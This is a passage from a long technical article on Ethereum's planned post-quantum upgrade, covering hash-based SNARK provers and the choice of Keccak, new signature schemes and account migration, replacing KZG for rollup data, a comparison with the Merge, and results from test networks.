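The new SNARKs use binary fields. The smallest binary field has two elements, 0 and 1. Its addition is XOR and its multiplication is AND, which are operations that ordinary hash functions use. Keccak's theta step took a lot of computation to prove over a prime field because it combines so many bits, but in a binary field it is just addition.

Two numbers are too few for the random questions in a proof, because a cheat could guess the right one half the time. Provers therefore also use larger binary fields, such as one with 2¹²⁸ elements. This used to waste space, because a single bit took up as much room as a large number. Benjamin Diamond and Jim Posen solved this with a system called Binius. a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments* explains that they built the large field in layers, each inside a field whose elements have twice as many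 bits, and made committing to a one-bit value take about half as much work as committing to a two-bit one.

Poseidon could also have moved to binary fields, and *Poseidon(2)b* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2025) presents versions designed for them. But those versions were even newer than the original, and proving ordinary hashes was about to become fast enough.

In June 2026 Bünz, Rothblum and Wang (2026), in *Flock*, presented a prover built for large batches of ordinary hashes. On one core of an M4 Max, it proved each second:

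- 82,100 BLAKE3 compressions
- 42,100 SHA-256 compressions
- 30,700 Keccak permutations

A compression or permutation is one run of the function's core, which handles one block of data. The order follows from how many times each function multiplies bits. Keccak's chi step performs 1,600 bit multiplications per round, or 38,400 in 24 rounds, while BLAKE3 needs only about 10,000 to add its 32-bit numbers.

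Proving a hash with Flock takes less than 250 times as long as computing it. Rothblum wrote on the blog of his company, Succinct, that general-purpose provers take ten thousand to a million times as long as the original computation. He says the figure for Flock is somewhat generous, because the ordinary hashes ran one at a time and without the special instructions Apple's processors have for SHA-256 and SHA-3.

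Flock is a research prototype written with help from coding agents, and its developers advise against using it in production. It proves many copies of one fixed circuit and can't run arbitrary programs. It can already prove hash chains and Merkle tree paths, but they say only that it could "in principle" be extended to check whole signatures.

Apart from the risk of attacks, Rothblum argues that adopting Poseidon would make it hard to change the field the proof system uses, because Poseidon is efficient to prove only in the field it was designed for. A SHA-256 or Keccak hash is the same whichever prover people use. He was on the advisory board of the Poseidon programme, so he knew the alternative well, though he also has a prover to promote.

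### Can the provers keep up?

The number of hashes that validators' votes would require is easy to estimate. About 28,000 validators vote in each slot, and checking one signature takes about 160 hashes:

28,000 × 160 ÷ 12 ≈ 374,000 hashes a second

The figure of 160 comes from Drake and colleagues' work on hash-based signatures, and it is close to the count for the design in the last section. That design takes 122 hashes to finish the chains, 32 to climb the tree, and about 11 more Keccak permutations to hash the ends of the 46 chains together, for a total of about 165.

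| Hash function | Proved per second on one core | Cores needed |
|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,100 | 4.6 |
| SHA-256 | 42,100 | 8.9 |
| Keccak | 30,700 | 12.2 |

So Keccak needs about twelve cores and BLAKE3 about five. In practice both would need more, because ten cores ran only eight times as fast as one in Flock's BLAKE3 test. Combining proofs, running the virtual machine and sending data over the network would also add work.

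The table also makes BLAKE3 look a little better than it is. Keccak-256 processes 136 bytes at a time, and BLAKE3 processes 64. Each step up the tree hashes two 32-byte fingerprints and a 20-byte random value. These total 84 bytes, which fit in one Keccak block but could take two BLAKE3 blocks. Unless the designers found a way around that, BLAKE3 would need about six cores instead of five.

*BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) describes a newer prover that is faster on a whole laptop. On the M4 Max's 12 performance cores, it proves 287,000 Keccak permutations, 401,000 SHA-256 hashes or 872,000 BLAKE3 hashes a second. Setty notes that all three rates exceed the 200,000 a second that Buterin estimated in 2024 would be enough for a post-quantum Ethereum. But Buterin made that estimate before Drake and colleagues published their signature design. At a threshold of 374,000 a second, SHA-256 just passes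 and Keccak falls short by almost a quarter.

Danga reports a higher figure from the Foundation's researchers, who say leanVM can prove more than 500,000 Keccak permutations a second on the hardware they have in mind. At that rate, one machine handling all the signatures would spend about three quarters of its time on their hashes alone, but aggregators would divide the work. A group of 512 signatures needs about 82,000 hashes, which would take a sixth of a second.

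Poseidon no longer has much of a speed advantage either. In May, leanVM proved 1,319 signatures a second, which amounted to roughly 210,000 Poseidon hashes a second. BinarySpartan proves more Keccak permutations than that per second on the same chip, though the comparison isn't exact because leanVM was checking complete signatures and BinarySpartan was proving only hashes.

AI helped make Poseidon unnecessary by improving the software that proves ordinary hashes, though it never seriously weakened Poseidon itself. When Drake announced the change, he cited about a million hashes a second on a laptop, well above Flock's published results. Ivezic attributes the difference to SNARK.fast, a project that uses AI to speed up proving software and that had no published paper or method at the time. Drake's claim looks reasonable given the Foundation's November figure for BLAKE3, about 2.2 million compressions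 a second on a 16-processor cloud machine.

### From "SHA or BLAKE" to Keccak-256

The choice of hash function had been open for months. In June, The Defiant reported that researchers were considering the original Poseidon, BLAKE3 and SHA-3 for validators' new keys. Drake's announcement in August ruled out Poseidon but left unclear which functions "SHA or BLAKE" meant, and different news reports took it to mean SHA-2, BLAKE2s or BLAKE3. Keccak could count as SHA, since SHA-3 is based on it.

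The Foundation's post of 24 November compared Keccak-256 with Poseidon, BLAKE3, BLAKE2 and SHA2-256. Cryptured's *Ethereum Foundation backs Keccak for post-quantum work* (2026) says the Foundation considered provers fast enough to let it put security margins and public scrutiny ahead of proving speed. If its two speed figures are for comparable machines, the Foundation accepted proving about four times slower with Keccak than with BLAKE3.

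Danga and Cryptured both give the Foundation's reasons for choosing Keccak, but neither says which researchers argued for it, whether any disagreed, or when BLAKE3 stopped being the favourite, if it ever was. That leaves some doubt about how settled the choice is, particularly for client developers who would have to implement it.

The recommendation covers three related functions, all of which use the same Keccak permutation:

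| Function | Planned use |
|---|---|
| Keccak-256 | General hashing |
| Keccak-duplex | Hashing inside proof systems, where the Fiat-Shamir transform needs it |
| SHAKE256 | Generating random-looking bits and deriving keys from a seed |

The Foundation chose Keccak-256 over the official standard SHA3-256 because Ethereum already uses Keccak-256, and supporting both would mean maintaining two nearly identical functions. Validators' software could use existing libraries to derive keys with SHAKE256, because that function is part of the official standard.

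The validators' side of Ethereum would take longer to change over completely. It organises blocks and other records in a format called SSZ and hashes them into trees, currently with SHA2-256. The Foundation recommends eventually moving those trees to Keccak-256, so clients would have to keep both hash functions for some time after validators start signing with the new keys.

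## User accounts, smart contracts and rollup data

Validators would all change signature schemes together at a hard fork. That wouldn't work for users' accounts, because people use them through many different wallets and some owners haven't looked at their accounts for years. The plan is to let owners switch one account at a time.

### Unused addresses and "bunker mode"

An Ethereum transaction doesn't include the sender's public key. Nodes calculate the key from the signature and the signed message, then hash it to get the sender's address. Until an account signs something, outsiders see only its address, a 160-bit hash. To steal from the account, they would have to find a key pair that gives the same address, which takes about 2¹⁶⁰ tries on an ordinary computer, or 2⁸⁰ with Grover's algorithm on a quantum computer. A contributor to *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*, a discussion on Ethereum's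 research forum, wasn't worried even by the lower figure, because each step would take much longer on a quantum computer.

Drake's advice of 7 October relies on this protection. He asked the industry to enter "bunker mode" by moving most funds to addresses that had never signed a transaction, starting with the largest custodians (Wise, 2026, *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*). He expected thieves to start with wallets whose keys were already visible. In December he said the move could help custodians and people with more than about $10 million or 50 bitcoin, EconoTimes reports. That threshold makes sense if the first attacks cost too much to use on smaller wallets.

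Wise points out that in 2008 Bitcoin's creator was already recommending a new key for every transaction. The advice suits Bitcoin better than Ethereum. A Bitcoin wallet can easily send the change from each payment to a new address, but an Ethereum account keeps its ether, tokens and loans in one place. Its key is visible after one payment, so an owner following this advice would have to move everything else to an unused address, ideally in the same block. Someone with twenty kinds of token would need about twenty extra transfers for each payment.

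A public key can also become visible without an Ethereum transaction. Signing in to a website with a wallet reveals the key to the website, and using the same account on a rollup reveals it there. Many wallets also derive a series of addresses from one "extended public key", which companion apps often store. If someone broke the curve, anyone holding that extended key could work out the private keys for the whole series, including those for addresses the owner had never used. *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH* recommends abandoning this way of deriving addresses.

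Drake conceded that leaving bunker mode safely would require new cryptography, because the first withdrawal reveals the public key while the transaction waits for a block. An attack that takes weeks would be too slow to exploit that wait, but a faster one might not be.

Like Buterin, Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, was less worried about this than Drake. Lindell saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened, according to *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026). But he said this in October, before the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December.

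### Letting an account check its own signatures

Ethereum has ordinary accounts, which a private key controls, and smart contracts, which run code. Only ordinary accounts can start a transaction today, and they must sign it with ECDSA. Buterin, lightclient and colleagues (2026), in *EIP-8141*, propose a new kind called a frame transaction, which would let an account's own code decide whether a signature is good enough:

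1. The transaction names the sending account and lists up to 64 steps, called frames.
2. A verification frame runs the account's code, which checks the signature by whatever method the owner has installed. This code can read the account's data but can't change it.
3. If the signature is valid, the code executes an instruction called APPROVE, which authorises the transaction, agrees to pay its fee, or both. If the code doesn't approve, the transaction is invalid.
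4. Later frames carry out the payment or whatever else the owner wanted.

Because authorising a transaction and paying for it are separate, one account can pay another's fees. In the current draft, the standard contract for these sponsors still uses ECDSA, so their fee money would stay exposed even if every user had switched away from it.

An account without code would still need an ECDSA signature. Its owner can already attach code to it through an earlier feature called delegation, but under the draft, accounts that delegate could still use the older kinds of transaction, so the old private key would keep working. To be fully protected, the owner would have to move to a new address with its own code, or Ethereum would need another rule that switches the old key off. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* says users won't have to migrate each asset separately, but this is true only if Ethereum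 adds such a rule.

Nodes also have to limit how much checking they do for free. Ethereum charges for computation and data in units called gas, but a node runs an account's checking code before it is certain that anyone will pay for it. An attacker could send thousands of transactions with slow checks and bad signatures. Under the draft, nodes would therefore pass on a transaction only if its checks needed at most 100,000 gas. A user with a more expensive check could still send the transaction privately to a block builder.

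According to Ethereum's *frames devnet 0*, developers scheduled the first test of frame transactions for 24 September on a network with three of Ethereum's transaction-processing clients.

### Which signature to use

leanXMSS relies on validators' fixed voting schedule. Users sign whenever they like, often from several devices, so they need a scheme that doesn't require a record of used keys.

SPHINCS+, the basis of the US standard SLH-DSA, picks a leaf of its tree by hashing the message with a random number. Two signatures sometimes land on the same leaf, so each leaf has to survive a little reuse. In one version, a leaf has six small trees with 2²⁴ secrets each. The message's hash picks one secret from each tree, and the signature reveals those six. If a second signature lands on the same leaf, six more secrets become public. A forger would then need a message whose hash picks an exposed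 secret in all six trees, and the chance of that is

(2 / 2²⁴)⁶ = 2⁻¹³⁸

The danger grows slowly with the number of signatures, so such schemes limit how many each key can make. NIST's original version allows 2⁶⁴, far more than a wallet needs. *SPHINCS minus*, a proposal for cheaper versions on Ethereum, notes that even an address at the 99.9th percentile of activity makes about 431 transactions a year. NIST has drafted smaller versions limited to 2²⁴ signatures, or about 17 million. An exchange sending 10,000 payments a day would reach that limit in about four and a half years and have to change keys.

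The table compares ECDSA with several hash-based candidates. *SPHINCS minus* gives the sizes, checking costs and signing work for the candidates, and Buterin and colleagues give them for ECDSA. The payment column is an estimate based on the prices in the frame transaction draft.

| Signature | Size | Gas to check | Gas for a simple payment | Hashes to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 65 bytes | 2,800 | 26,000 | Almost none |
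| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128-24, from NIST's draft | 3,856 bytes | 142,000 | 266,000 | 1.07 billion |
| The same scheme with Keccak-256 | 3,856 bytes | 94,000 | 266,000 | 1.07 billion |
| C13, for laptops | 3,704 bytes | 127,000 | 256,000 | 4.3 million |
| C12, for hardware wallets | 6,512 bytes | 276,000 | 436,000 | 36,600 |

The proposal rounds the cost of checking the NIST-style version to 150,000 gas. Replacing SHA-256 with Keccak-256 cuts that by about a third, because Ethereum has a built-in instruction for Keccak that uses little gas. The change saves nothing on a simple payment, because the draft sets a minimum charge of 64 gas per byte for data, and that minimum exceeds the ordinary charge for all four hash-based signatures in the table. The user would pay about ten times as much as with ECDSA whichever hash the signature used.

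The Keccak version is the only hash-based scheme in the table that fits under the relay limit of 100,000 gas, with about 6,000 to spare. But signing with it takes a billion hashes. The chip in a Ledger Nano S+, a small device for storing keys, needed 47.5 seconds to make a C12 signature. At that speed, a billion hashes would take about 16 days, though saving intermediate results would shorten that. The researchers are working on a companion scheme called JARDIN, which they say signs in 3 seconds on such chips.

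According to *EIP-8288* (Buterin and Coratger, 2026), lattice signatures take up less space than hash-based ones, but checking either kind in a contract uses about the same amount of gas. Two other drafts, EIP-8051 and EIP-8052, would add built-in checks for lattice signatures to reduce the gas needed. Frame transactions would let an account owner install either kind of signature or require both.

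### One proof for a whole block

EIP-8288 would apply the validators' solution to users' transactions. A transaction would carry a 96-byte record identifying the signature scheme, the message and the public key, while the signature would travel separately. About once a second, nodes would combine the signatures they received into a SNARK and pass it on. The block builder would merge these proofs into one covering every transaction in the block. The account's code would only need to check for a record with the right key, because the whole block is invalid if the proof doesn't cover that record.

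*SPHINCS minus* gives a figure of 3,000 gas per signature. The current draft adds 30,000 for the transaction's share of the proof, for a total of 33,000. A simple payment would then need roughly 60,000 gas, a bit over twice what it needs today but less than a quarter of what it would need with the signature inside the transaction. The proof takes up hundreds of kilobytes however few signatures it covers, so sending the signatures themselves can take less space when there are fewer than about a hundred.

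The draft is unfinished. It caps every bundle that nodes exchange at 16 signatures, even the combined bundles that are supposed to cover all pending transactions. It allows only one signature scheme, leanSPHINCS. Users who prefer another scheme would eventually be able to prove their signature on their own device and submit that proof, but the draft doesn't permit this yet.

It also assumes a different hash function for part of the proof, with BLAKE3 as the favourite, although the Foundation's researchers have since recommended Keccak. *SPHINCS minus* had ruled out Keccak signatures here because proving them took too much computation, but that reason is now weaker. By the proposal's estimate, checking a Keccak signature takes about 300 hashes. At the Foundation's claimed rate of 500,000 hashes a second, one machine could prove around 1,700 signatures a second, compared with the few dozen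 transactions Ethereum processes in that time.

A more lasting objection is that every account using the shared proof would depend on the same software. A flaw in the proof system could let someone forge signatures for all of these accounts at once, whereas a flaw in one wallet's checking code exposes only that wallet's users. Owners with a lot to lose might reasonably pay more to have signatures checked inside their own accounts.

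### Accounts whose owners don't respond

None of this helps an account whose owner has died, lost the key or stopped following Ethereum. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* cites a Foundation figure of about 0.1% for dormant funds at risk. If that means 0.1% of all ether, it is around 120,000 ether, worth roughly $170 million. Bitcoin's problem looks far larger. Stone reports an estimate that 31% of all bitcoin sits at addresses with visible keys, though that includes funds whose active owners could move them.

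Ethereum's community hasn't agreed on what to do, and each option has a serious drawback:

| Option | Argument for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the accounts alone | Nobody interferes with anyone's property | Whoever breaks the keys first takes the money |
| Freeze them permanently after a deadline | Thieves get nothing | Neither do owners who miss the deadline |
| Freeze them but allow recovery | Many owners can get their funds back | Some owners can't prove that an account is theirs |

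Recovery would follow Buterin's 2024 emergency plan, which relies on most wallets deriving their private keys from a secret seed phrase. The owner would prove they know a secret that hashes to the account's private key, without revealing the secret. Ethereum would then attach new signature-checking code to the account.

This works badly for many of the oldest accounts, which are probably the most likely to be dormant. Early wallets often generated a private key directly, without a seed phrase. Some custodians also split a key among several machines so that no machine ever holds all of it, and they may not have a seed either. Without a seed, owners could not recover their accounts after a freeze.

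Freezing can hurt active users too. If Alice has borrowed against her ether and the price falls, she may need to add collateral. She can't do that while her account is frozen, so the lending contract will sell her ether. The rules would have to exempt some transactions or freeze the lending contracts as well, which would affect even more people.

No organisation has the authority to order a freeze. A freeze would require a hard fork, which could split the network as the reversal of the 2016 theft did. It would be easier to defend if the community agreed on the rules and a deadline well before an attack, when nobody knew whose money would be affected.

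### Contracts, shared wallets and staking pools

Many contracts check ECDSA signatures themselves, using a built-in function called ecrecover. For example, Alice can sign a message that allows a trading application to spend 100 of her tokens. The token contract uses ecrecover to calculate the signer's address and compares it with hers, without checking the code in Alice's account. If she kept her old address and switched her account to hash-based signatures, someone who had broken her old key could still sign such a message and take her tokens. A new account with its own code avoids this, because its address doesn't come from a public key.

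*Tasklist for post-quantum ETH* discusses what to do with such functions. One contributor expected Ethereum to phase out ECDSA but keep ecrecover available as ordinary code, so that old contracts would still run. Another opposed changing existing functions, arguing that a contract with weak security is better than one that no longer works. Both approaches leave old contracts open to forged signatures. Disabling ecrecover would stop the forgeries but would lock up funds in contracts that nobody can update. A narrower rule could make ecrecover reject only addresses whose owners have switched off their ECDSA keys.

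Multi-signature wallets are contracts that release funds when enough owners sign, for example three of five. They are easier to repair if the owners can vote to replace their keys and the contract accepts signatures from accounts with code. If the contract recognises only ECDSA, the owners have to move the funds to a new wallet. Three signatures of 3,856 bytes each would use at least 740,000 gas for data, compared with 99,000 through the shared proof. Companies, exchanges and software projects keep large sums in these wallets, so they have a strong reason to want the shared proof.

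Basis Desk reports that staking pools and tools that rely on BLS also need to be reworked, but there don't appear to be detailed proposals for them yet. Some pools divide one validator's key among several operators so no single operator can misuse it. Each operator signs with one part of the key, and the BLS signatures combine into a valid signature for the whole key. With hash-based signatures, the operators could jointly compute the hashes without revealing their parts to one another, but that is much slower. Alternatively, Ethereum could let several separate keys control one validator. Contracts that check validators' BLS votes to pass messages between blockchains would need to check a SNARK instead, which is hard to do cheaply inside a contract.

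### Checking rollup data without KZG

Nodes have to make sure that a rollup's operator has really published its data, but downloading all of it would limit how much data Ethereum can carry. They check small random pieces instead. The software extends a blob's 4,096 numbers with 4,096 further values of its polynomial *p*. Any half of the 8,192 values is enough to recover the rest. It then divides them into 128 cells, and a typical node asks for at least eight. If an operator has released less than half of the cells, the chance that all eight are available is below

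(1/2)⁸ = 1/256

One node could be unlucky, but thousands of nodes asking for different cells would almost certainly notice.

KZG lets each node check that a cell really belongs to the blob. To prove that *p*(*z*) = *y*, the software divides *p*(*X*) − *y* by *X* − *z*. The division leaves no remainder only if the claim is true. The proof is the result *q*, evaluated at the secret number *s* and turned into a point on the curve. The extra structure of BLS12-381 lets a node check that

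*p*(*s*) − *y* = *q*(*s*)(*s* − *z*)

without knowing *s*. A similar proof covers all 64 values in a cell and takes 48 bytes.

All of this fails if someone learns *s*. The ceremony that created *s* published a list of points, and a quantum computer could recover *s* from them. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* therefore can't be right that one honest participant was enough to make the ceremony secure even against quantum computers.

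A Merkle tree could do part of KZG's job. The operator would hash the 128 cells into a tree and publish the root, and each cell would come with the seven hashes needed to check it against the root. But a tree proves only that a cell is in the operator's list. The operator could fill half the list with random numbers, and nodes would still receive every cell they asked for, even though the cells didn't form one blob. KZG rules this out because the commitment always refers to a single polynomial. The hash-based design therefore adds a SNARK showing that the operator extended the data correctly.

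The Foundation doesn't appear to have published a size or proving time for this replacement, but a rough estimate is possible:

| | KZG | Merkle tree and SNARK |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with each 2,048-byte cell | 48 bytes | 224 bytes |
| Extra proof that the data is consistent | None | About 128 to 512 KB |
| Keccak permutations to prove for 100 blobs | None | About 220,000 |

The larger cell proofs add only about 8% to what a node downloads when it samples. The SNARK is the bigger problem. The range in the table is Buterin and Coratger's figure for hash-based proofs in general. A blob is only 128 KB, so a separate proof for each blob would at least double the data. Sharing one proof among all the blobs in a block would fix that, but someone would have to make or merge it within seconds. At the Foundation's claimed rate for leanVM, proving the hashes for 100 blobs would take under half a second.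 Proving that the extra values are correct would take additional time, but there is no published figure for how much.

Lattice-based commitments were the other main candidate. According to EconoTimes, Drake says the upgrade includes hash-based sampling and a machine-checked proof of each implementation.

Some rollups would also have to change their contracts, which use a built-in KZG function to check values from their blobs. Each blob's identifier already begins with a version number, so Ethereum could add a second kind of commitment that is distinguishable from the first. Nodes delete blobs after about 18 days, which limits the damage if KZG is later broken. Archives that keep older blobs should record ordinary hashes of them now, because after a break a KZG commitment would no longer prove that an old copy was genuine.

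### Rollups that rely on their own proofs

Replacing KZG protects the data a rollup posts but not necessarily the proofs that its transactions were correct. For these proofs, many rollups use SNARKs based on BN254, the curve the Foundation now considers insecure. Someone who could forge such a proof might withdraw other users' money from the rollup.

Some rollups use STARKs, which are proofs that need only hashes. Even these rollups aren't always safe, because developers often wrap a STARK inside a small BN254 proof to save gas before sending it to Ethereum. At 64 gas per byte, a 256 KB STARK would use up the entire 16.8 million gas that the frame transaction draft allows for one transaction, leaving none to verify the proof. EIP-8288 would reduce the charge to 60,000 gas by including STARKs in the block's shared proof, but the draft doesn't allow this yet. Until it does, a rollup that drops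 BN254 has to accept much higher costs or find another way to compress its proofs.

Rollups also have their own user accounts, most of which use ECDSA. An Ethereum upgrade wouldn't change these accounts, so each rollup would have to adopt frame transactions or something similar itself.

### Encrypted data that is already public

A rollup or payment application can stop forged proofs by replacing its proof system, but that doesn't protect encrypted data already copied. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* points out that anyone can download years of encrypted records from a blockchain. On most other networks, an eavesdropper has to intercept the messages.

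The exposed records include amounts and balances in some private payment systems, and the data behind stealth addresses, which let someone receive several payments without revealing that they went to the same person. The sender and recipient usually combine elliptic-curve keys to agree on a shared secret. Someone who broke those keys could link the payments to the recipient and, in some systems, read complete financial histories.

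ML-KEM could replace elliptic curves in new stealth payments, but its messages are 1,088 bytes, 33 times the size of a compressed curve point. Putting them in blobs would be cheaper than storing them permanently, but recipients would have to collect them within 18 days. A separate server could store the messages and let recipients find theirs without revealing which ones they wanted. This currently takes about 20 GB of memory, and recipients would depend on the server staying online.

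ML-KEM also uses structured lattices, and Anthropic said its November results had lowered its long-term confidence in them. Hashes alone can't replace ML-KEM, but privacy applications can combine it with an elliptic-curve exchange, as Chrome does, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. A quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve exchange, however, leaving the encrypted records dependent on lattices alone.

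*Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* recommends that new applications avoid storing long-lived data under elliptic-curve encryption alone, and that developers list existing systems that store data this way.

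## Why the Foundation calls the upgrade harder than the Merge

Basis Desk reports that developers consider the move to hash-based cryptography more complex than the Merge of September 2022, which replaced Ethereum's entire method of agreeing on blocks and went smoothly.

### What the Merge involved

Until 2022, Ethereum used proof of work, in which miners raced to solve a difficult but otherwise useless computation, and the winner added the next block. Under proof of stake, validators add blocks by voting, with their deposits at risk.

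Developers first built the new system as a separate network, the Beacon Chain, which started on 1 December 2020 with about 21,000 validators. The validators locked up real ether and earned rewards for voting. For 21 months they produced blocks that contained no users' transactions, while miners kept running the Ethereum that people used.

This limited the harm a mistake could do. In May 2022 the Beacon Chain dropped seven blocks in a row because some validators had installed a new rule for choosing between competing blocks and others hadn't. After the Merge, the same fault could have undone more than a minute of payments.

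Developers had to rehearse the transaction side separately. Between June and August 2022 they switched three public test networks, Ropsten, Sepolia and Goerli, to proof of stake. From April they also ran shadow forks, configuring a few nodes on the real Ethereum network to switch early. Those nodes split from the real chain with a full copy of its accounts and kept receiving real users' transactions, so developers could watch the new software under a realistic load without risking anyone's money.

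On 15 September 2022, the miners' total work passed a threshold that developers had set in advance. Every updated node then stopped accepting mined blocks and took the next block from the Beacon Chain. Validators finalized the change about 15 minutes later.

People who owned ether didn't have to do anything for the Merge. Their addresses, keys and balances stayed the same, and so did the contracts they used. Miners lost their income, and validators who had relied on someone else's node to follow Ethereum's transactions had to run their own. Developers also kept the Merge small by leaving out features such as validator withdrawals, which weren't possible until April 2023.

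Even this much rehearsal missed a threat to the network that existed from the Merge until the Dencun hard fork, about eighteen months later. The Ethereum Foundation disclosed it in a March 2024 notice on its *Security* page.

### The two upgrades compared

The last column shows which differences the Foundation or its researchers have named as difficulties and which are inferences from the two designs.

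| | The Merge | The PQAI upgrade | Named or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Ethereum that change | How the network agrees on blocks | Validators' votes, users' accounts and rollup data | Named |
| Trial beside the live network | 21 months on the Beacon Chain, with real deposits | Early key registration and a limited first version, but no full parallel chain | Inferred |
| Who needs new keys | Nobody on the day | Every validator, and eventually the owners of most accounts | Named |
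| New cryptographic code | Very little, since the Beacon Chain already used BLS | New signatures, new proof software and a new way to check blobs | Need for hardening named; comparison inferred |
| Home stakers | A second program and a large drive | Signatures about 30 times larger, and heavy computation for anyone who combines them | Named |
| Time available | Developers could postpone it, and did | An attacker could arrive first | Urgency named; comparison inferred |

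The lack of a parallel chain is probably the most important of these differences. By the time of the Merge in September 2022, both halves of the merged system had already run at full scale. The Beacon Chain had more than 400,000 validators, and the other half was the Ethereum network people had used for seven years. Developers mainly had to show that the two worked together.

The new signatures have no such record, and a shadow fork couldn't supply one. Developers can copy Ethereum's accounts and its list of validators, but not the validators' private keys, so they would have to sign with their own keys on their own machines.

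The Ethereum Foundation's September plan includes a partial substitute, an intermediate stage that would add a post-quantum "heartbeat" before the full replacement. The heartbeat would keep the network running with reduced guarantees if elliptic curves failed. Researchers were still working out those guarantees, but blocks wouldn't get full economic finality, the assurance that reversing them would cost attackers a large part of the deposited ether. If this stage ships first, some of the new cryptography will have run on the real network before everything depends on it.

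Changing keys is the other big difference. Validators created their BLS keys when they joined the Beacon Chain, so the Merge required no new ones. Coratger and colleagues describe the coming change as "high-friction, high-stakes", because validators have to take their most sensitive secrets out of offline storage and run unfamiliar software on them.

There are far fewer operators than the 898,286 validators, since some companies run thousands each. An operator can also merge up to 64 minimum-size validators into one, which would reduce the number of keys to replace and votes to prove.

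But some people will be late. Since April 2023, the oldest validators have been able to replace the BLS key that controls their withdrawals with an ordinary address, and they can't withdraw anything until they do. More than three years later, some still hadn't switched. In its September plan, the Foundation supports EIP-8365, a proposal to start retiring these BLS withdrawal keys. If people put off a change that gives them access to their own money, a deadline for new voting keys will probably need the penalties that Coratger and colleagues suggest.

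Accounts will take longer still to migrate. According to *Post-Quantum Ethereum*, there are hundreds of millions of them, and they will not all switch on a single "flag day."

Developers have less freedom to delay replacing elliptic curves when a test goes badly than they had with the Merge. Delaying the Merge meant more months of mining and wasted electricity, but a late replacement for elliptic curves could allow theft.

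### Where the new upgrade is easier

The Merge had to happen at one moment because miners and validators couldn't both have the final say over the same block, but the PQAI upgrade can arrive in several hard forks. Under the September plan, the key registry would come in the fork called I\*, the intermediate protections in J\*, and validators' full post-quantum votes in L\* or possibly K\*. A problem in one fork could delay the next without stopping the network.

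That advantage is smaller for validators' votes than for the rest. The Foundation wants to hold the consensus components until the design is complete, so the riskiest part of the upgrade would still arrive more or less at once. The forks would also overlap, and the Foundation expects the work to need more people than any earlier series of forks.

Developers may also have rebuilt the voting system by then. The leading candidate for the main feature of I\* separates block production from the votes that finalize blocks, to cut the wait for finality from minutes to seconds. Developers would then be adding the new signatures to a voting system that had been live for only a few forks.

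Users' accounts really are easier to handle in stages, because each owner can switch separately.

Developers also have better tools than in 2022. AI agents can write code and machine-checked proofs, which helps with the labour shortage, although attackers have AI too. *Building a Minimalist Post-Quantum Ethereum Client*, by LambdaClass, the company behind the client ethlambda, credits shared specifications, cryptographic libraries and test equipment with making a new client much easier to start. The Beacon Chain had nothing like them at such an early stage.

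If every client calls the same shared library to check proofs, a bug in that library affects them all, and the security team won't find it through its nightly comparison.

The new upgrade should be politically easier than the Merge, which put an industry of miners out of business, because no comparable group depends on elliptic curves for its income.

The Foundation's comparison is fair as a description of the total work. The Merge was probably more frightening on the day, since a failed switch could have stopped the whole network, but the developers had spent nearly two years working to make it go smoothly.

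### The test networks before November

The Foundation supported its announcement with news of a first test network for the new consensus design. A devnet, as developers call such a network, is a short-lived one on which they try out unfinished changes. This wasn't the first devnet with post-quantum signatures. Another series had been running for most of 2026, and the agenda for a weekly developers' call, *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #34, April 8, 2026*, lists what each network in it added:

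| Network | What it added |
|---|---|
| Devnet-0 | New clients working together |
| Devnet-1 | Signing and checking with post-quantum signatures |
| Devnet-2 | Combining signatures into a proof |
| Devnet-3 | Separate aggregators for separate groups of validators, called subnets |
| Devnet-4 | Proofs that combine other proofs |

On Devnet-0, three new clients, Ream, Zeam and Qlean, agreed on final blocks under a simplified voting system, as *PQDevnet0* describes. The devnet didn't use post-quantum signatures. More teams joined later, and *A more secure Ethereum* mentions weekly devnets with more than ten teams.

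Individual signatures caused little trouble. On Devnet-1, clients usually signed in 5 to 25 milliseconds and checked a signature in about 5, fast enough for four-second slots. The difficulties began when developers tried to combine signatures.

Some were ordinary software faults. *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #30, March 11, 2026* reports that ethlambda ran out of memory whenever the network stopped finalizing blocks, and that Qlean wouldn't accept blocks after a restart. These faults compound each other when validators fail to agree for a while. Some nodes run out of memory and crash, and others that restart can't rejoin, so the network has even fewer votes with which to recover.

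At the end of April, Devnet-4 stopped finalizing after slot 110, about seven minutes after it started if its slots also lasted four seconds. *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #37, April 29, 2026* reports that both copies of Ream crashed while the other clients kept producing blocks. By early June, one team had a stable version with 64 nodes, according to *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #42, June 3, 2026*.

Devnet-5 replaced the separate proof for each vote in a block with a single proof covering all of them. LambdaClass reports that a full block shrank from several megabytes to about 200 KB. Smaller blocks matter to home stakers because downloading one every 12 seconds takes only about 0.13 megabits per second, not counting duplicate copies from other nodes.

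Making the proofs was slower. In May, two developers found that combining signatures took too long with more than two subnets, and people on an interop call suggested giving aggregators more processor cores (*Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #40, May 20, 2026*). This is some evidence for the worry that operators with powerful machines will end up doing most of the proving.

A month later Zeam had 32 nodes finalizing blocks across four subnets. But the developer of another client, Lantern, reported that one type of combined proof took 2.8 seconds on average and that building some blocks was delayed by more than 10 seconds. *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #45, June 24, 2026* attributes gaps in finality to those delays. A client that needs 10 seconds to build a block misses a four-second slot, and even in one of Ethereum's 12-second slots it would have very little time left to send the block out.

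The results in July were mixed. Finality stalled at about 9,000 slots in Zeam's runs. The team blamed slow block production and aggregation, since the slowest 5% of attempts took about four seconds or more. The ethlambda team kept a four-subnet network finalizing for 44,941 slots, or about 50 hours at four seconds per slot. Both results come from *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #48, July 22, 2026*. Its agenda also included Flock, the prover for ordinary hash functions, three weeks before Drake dropped Poseidon.

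These networks were small. In *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #43, June 10, 2026*, a team described one with 24 nodes and 24 validators. The clients also lacked important parts of Ethereum, such as rewards and penalties.

### What changed in November

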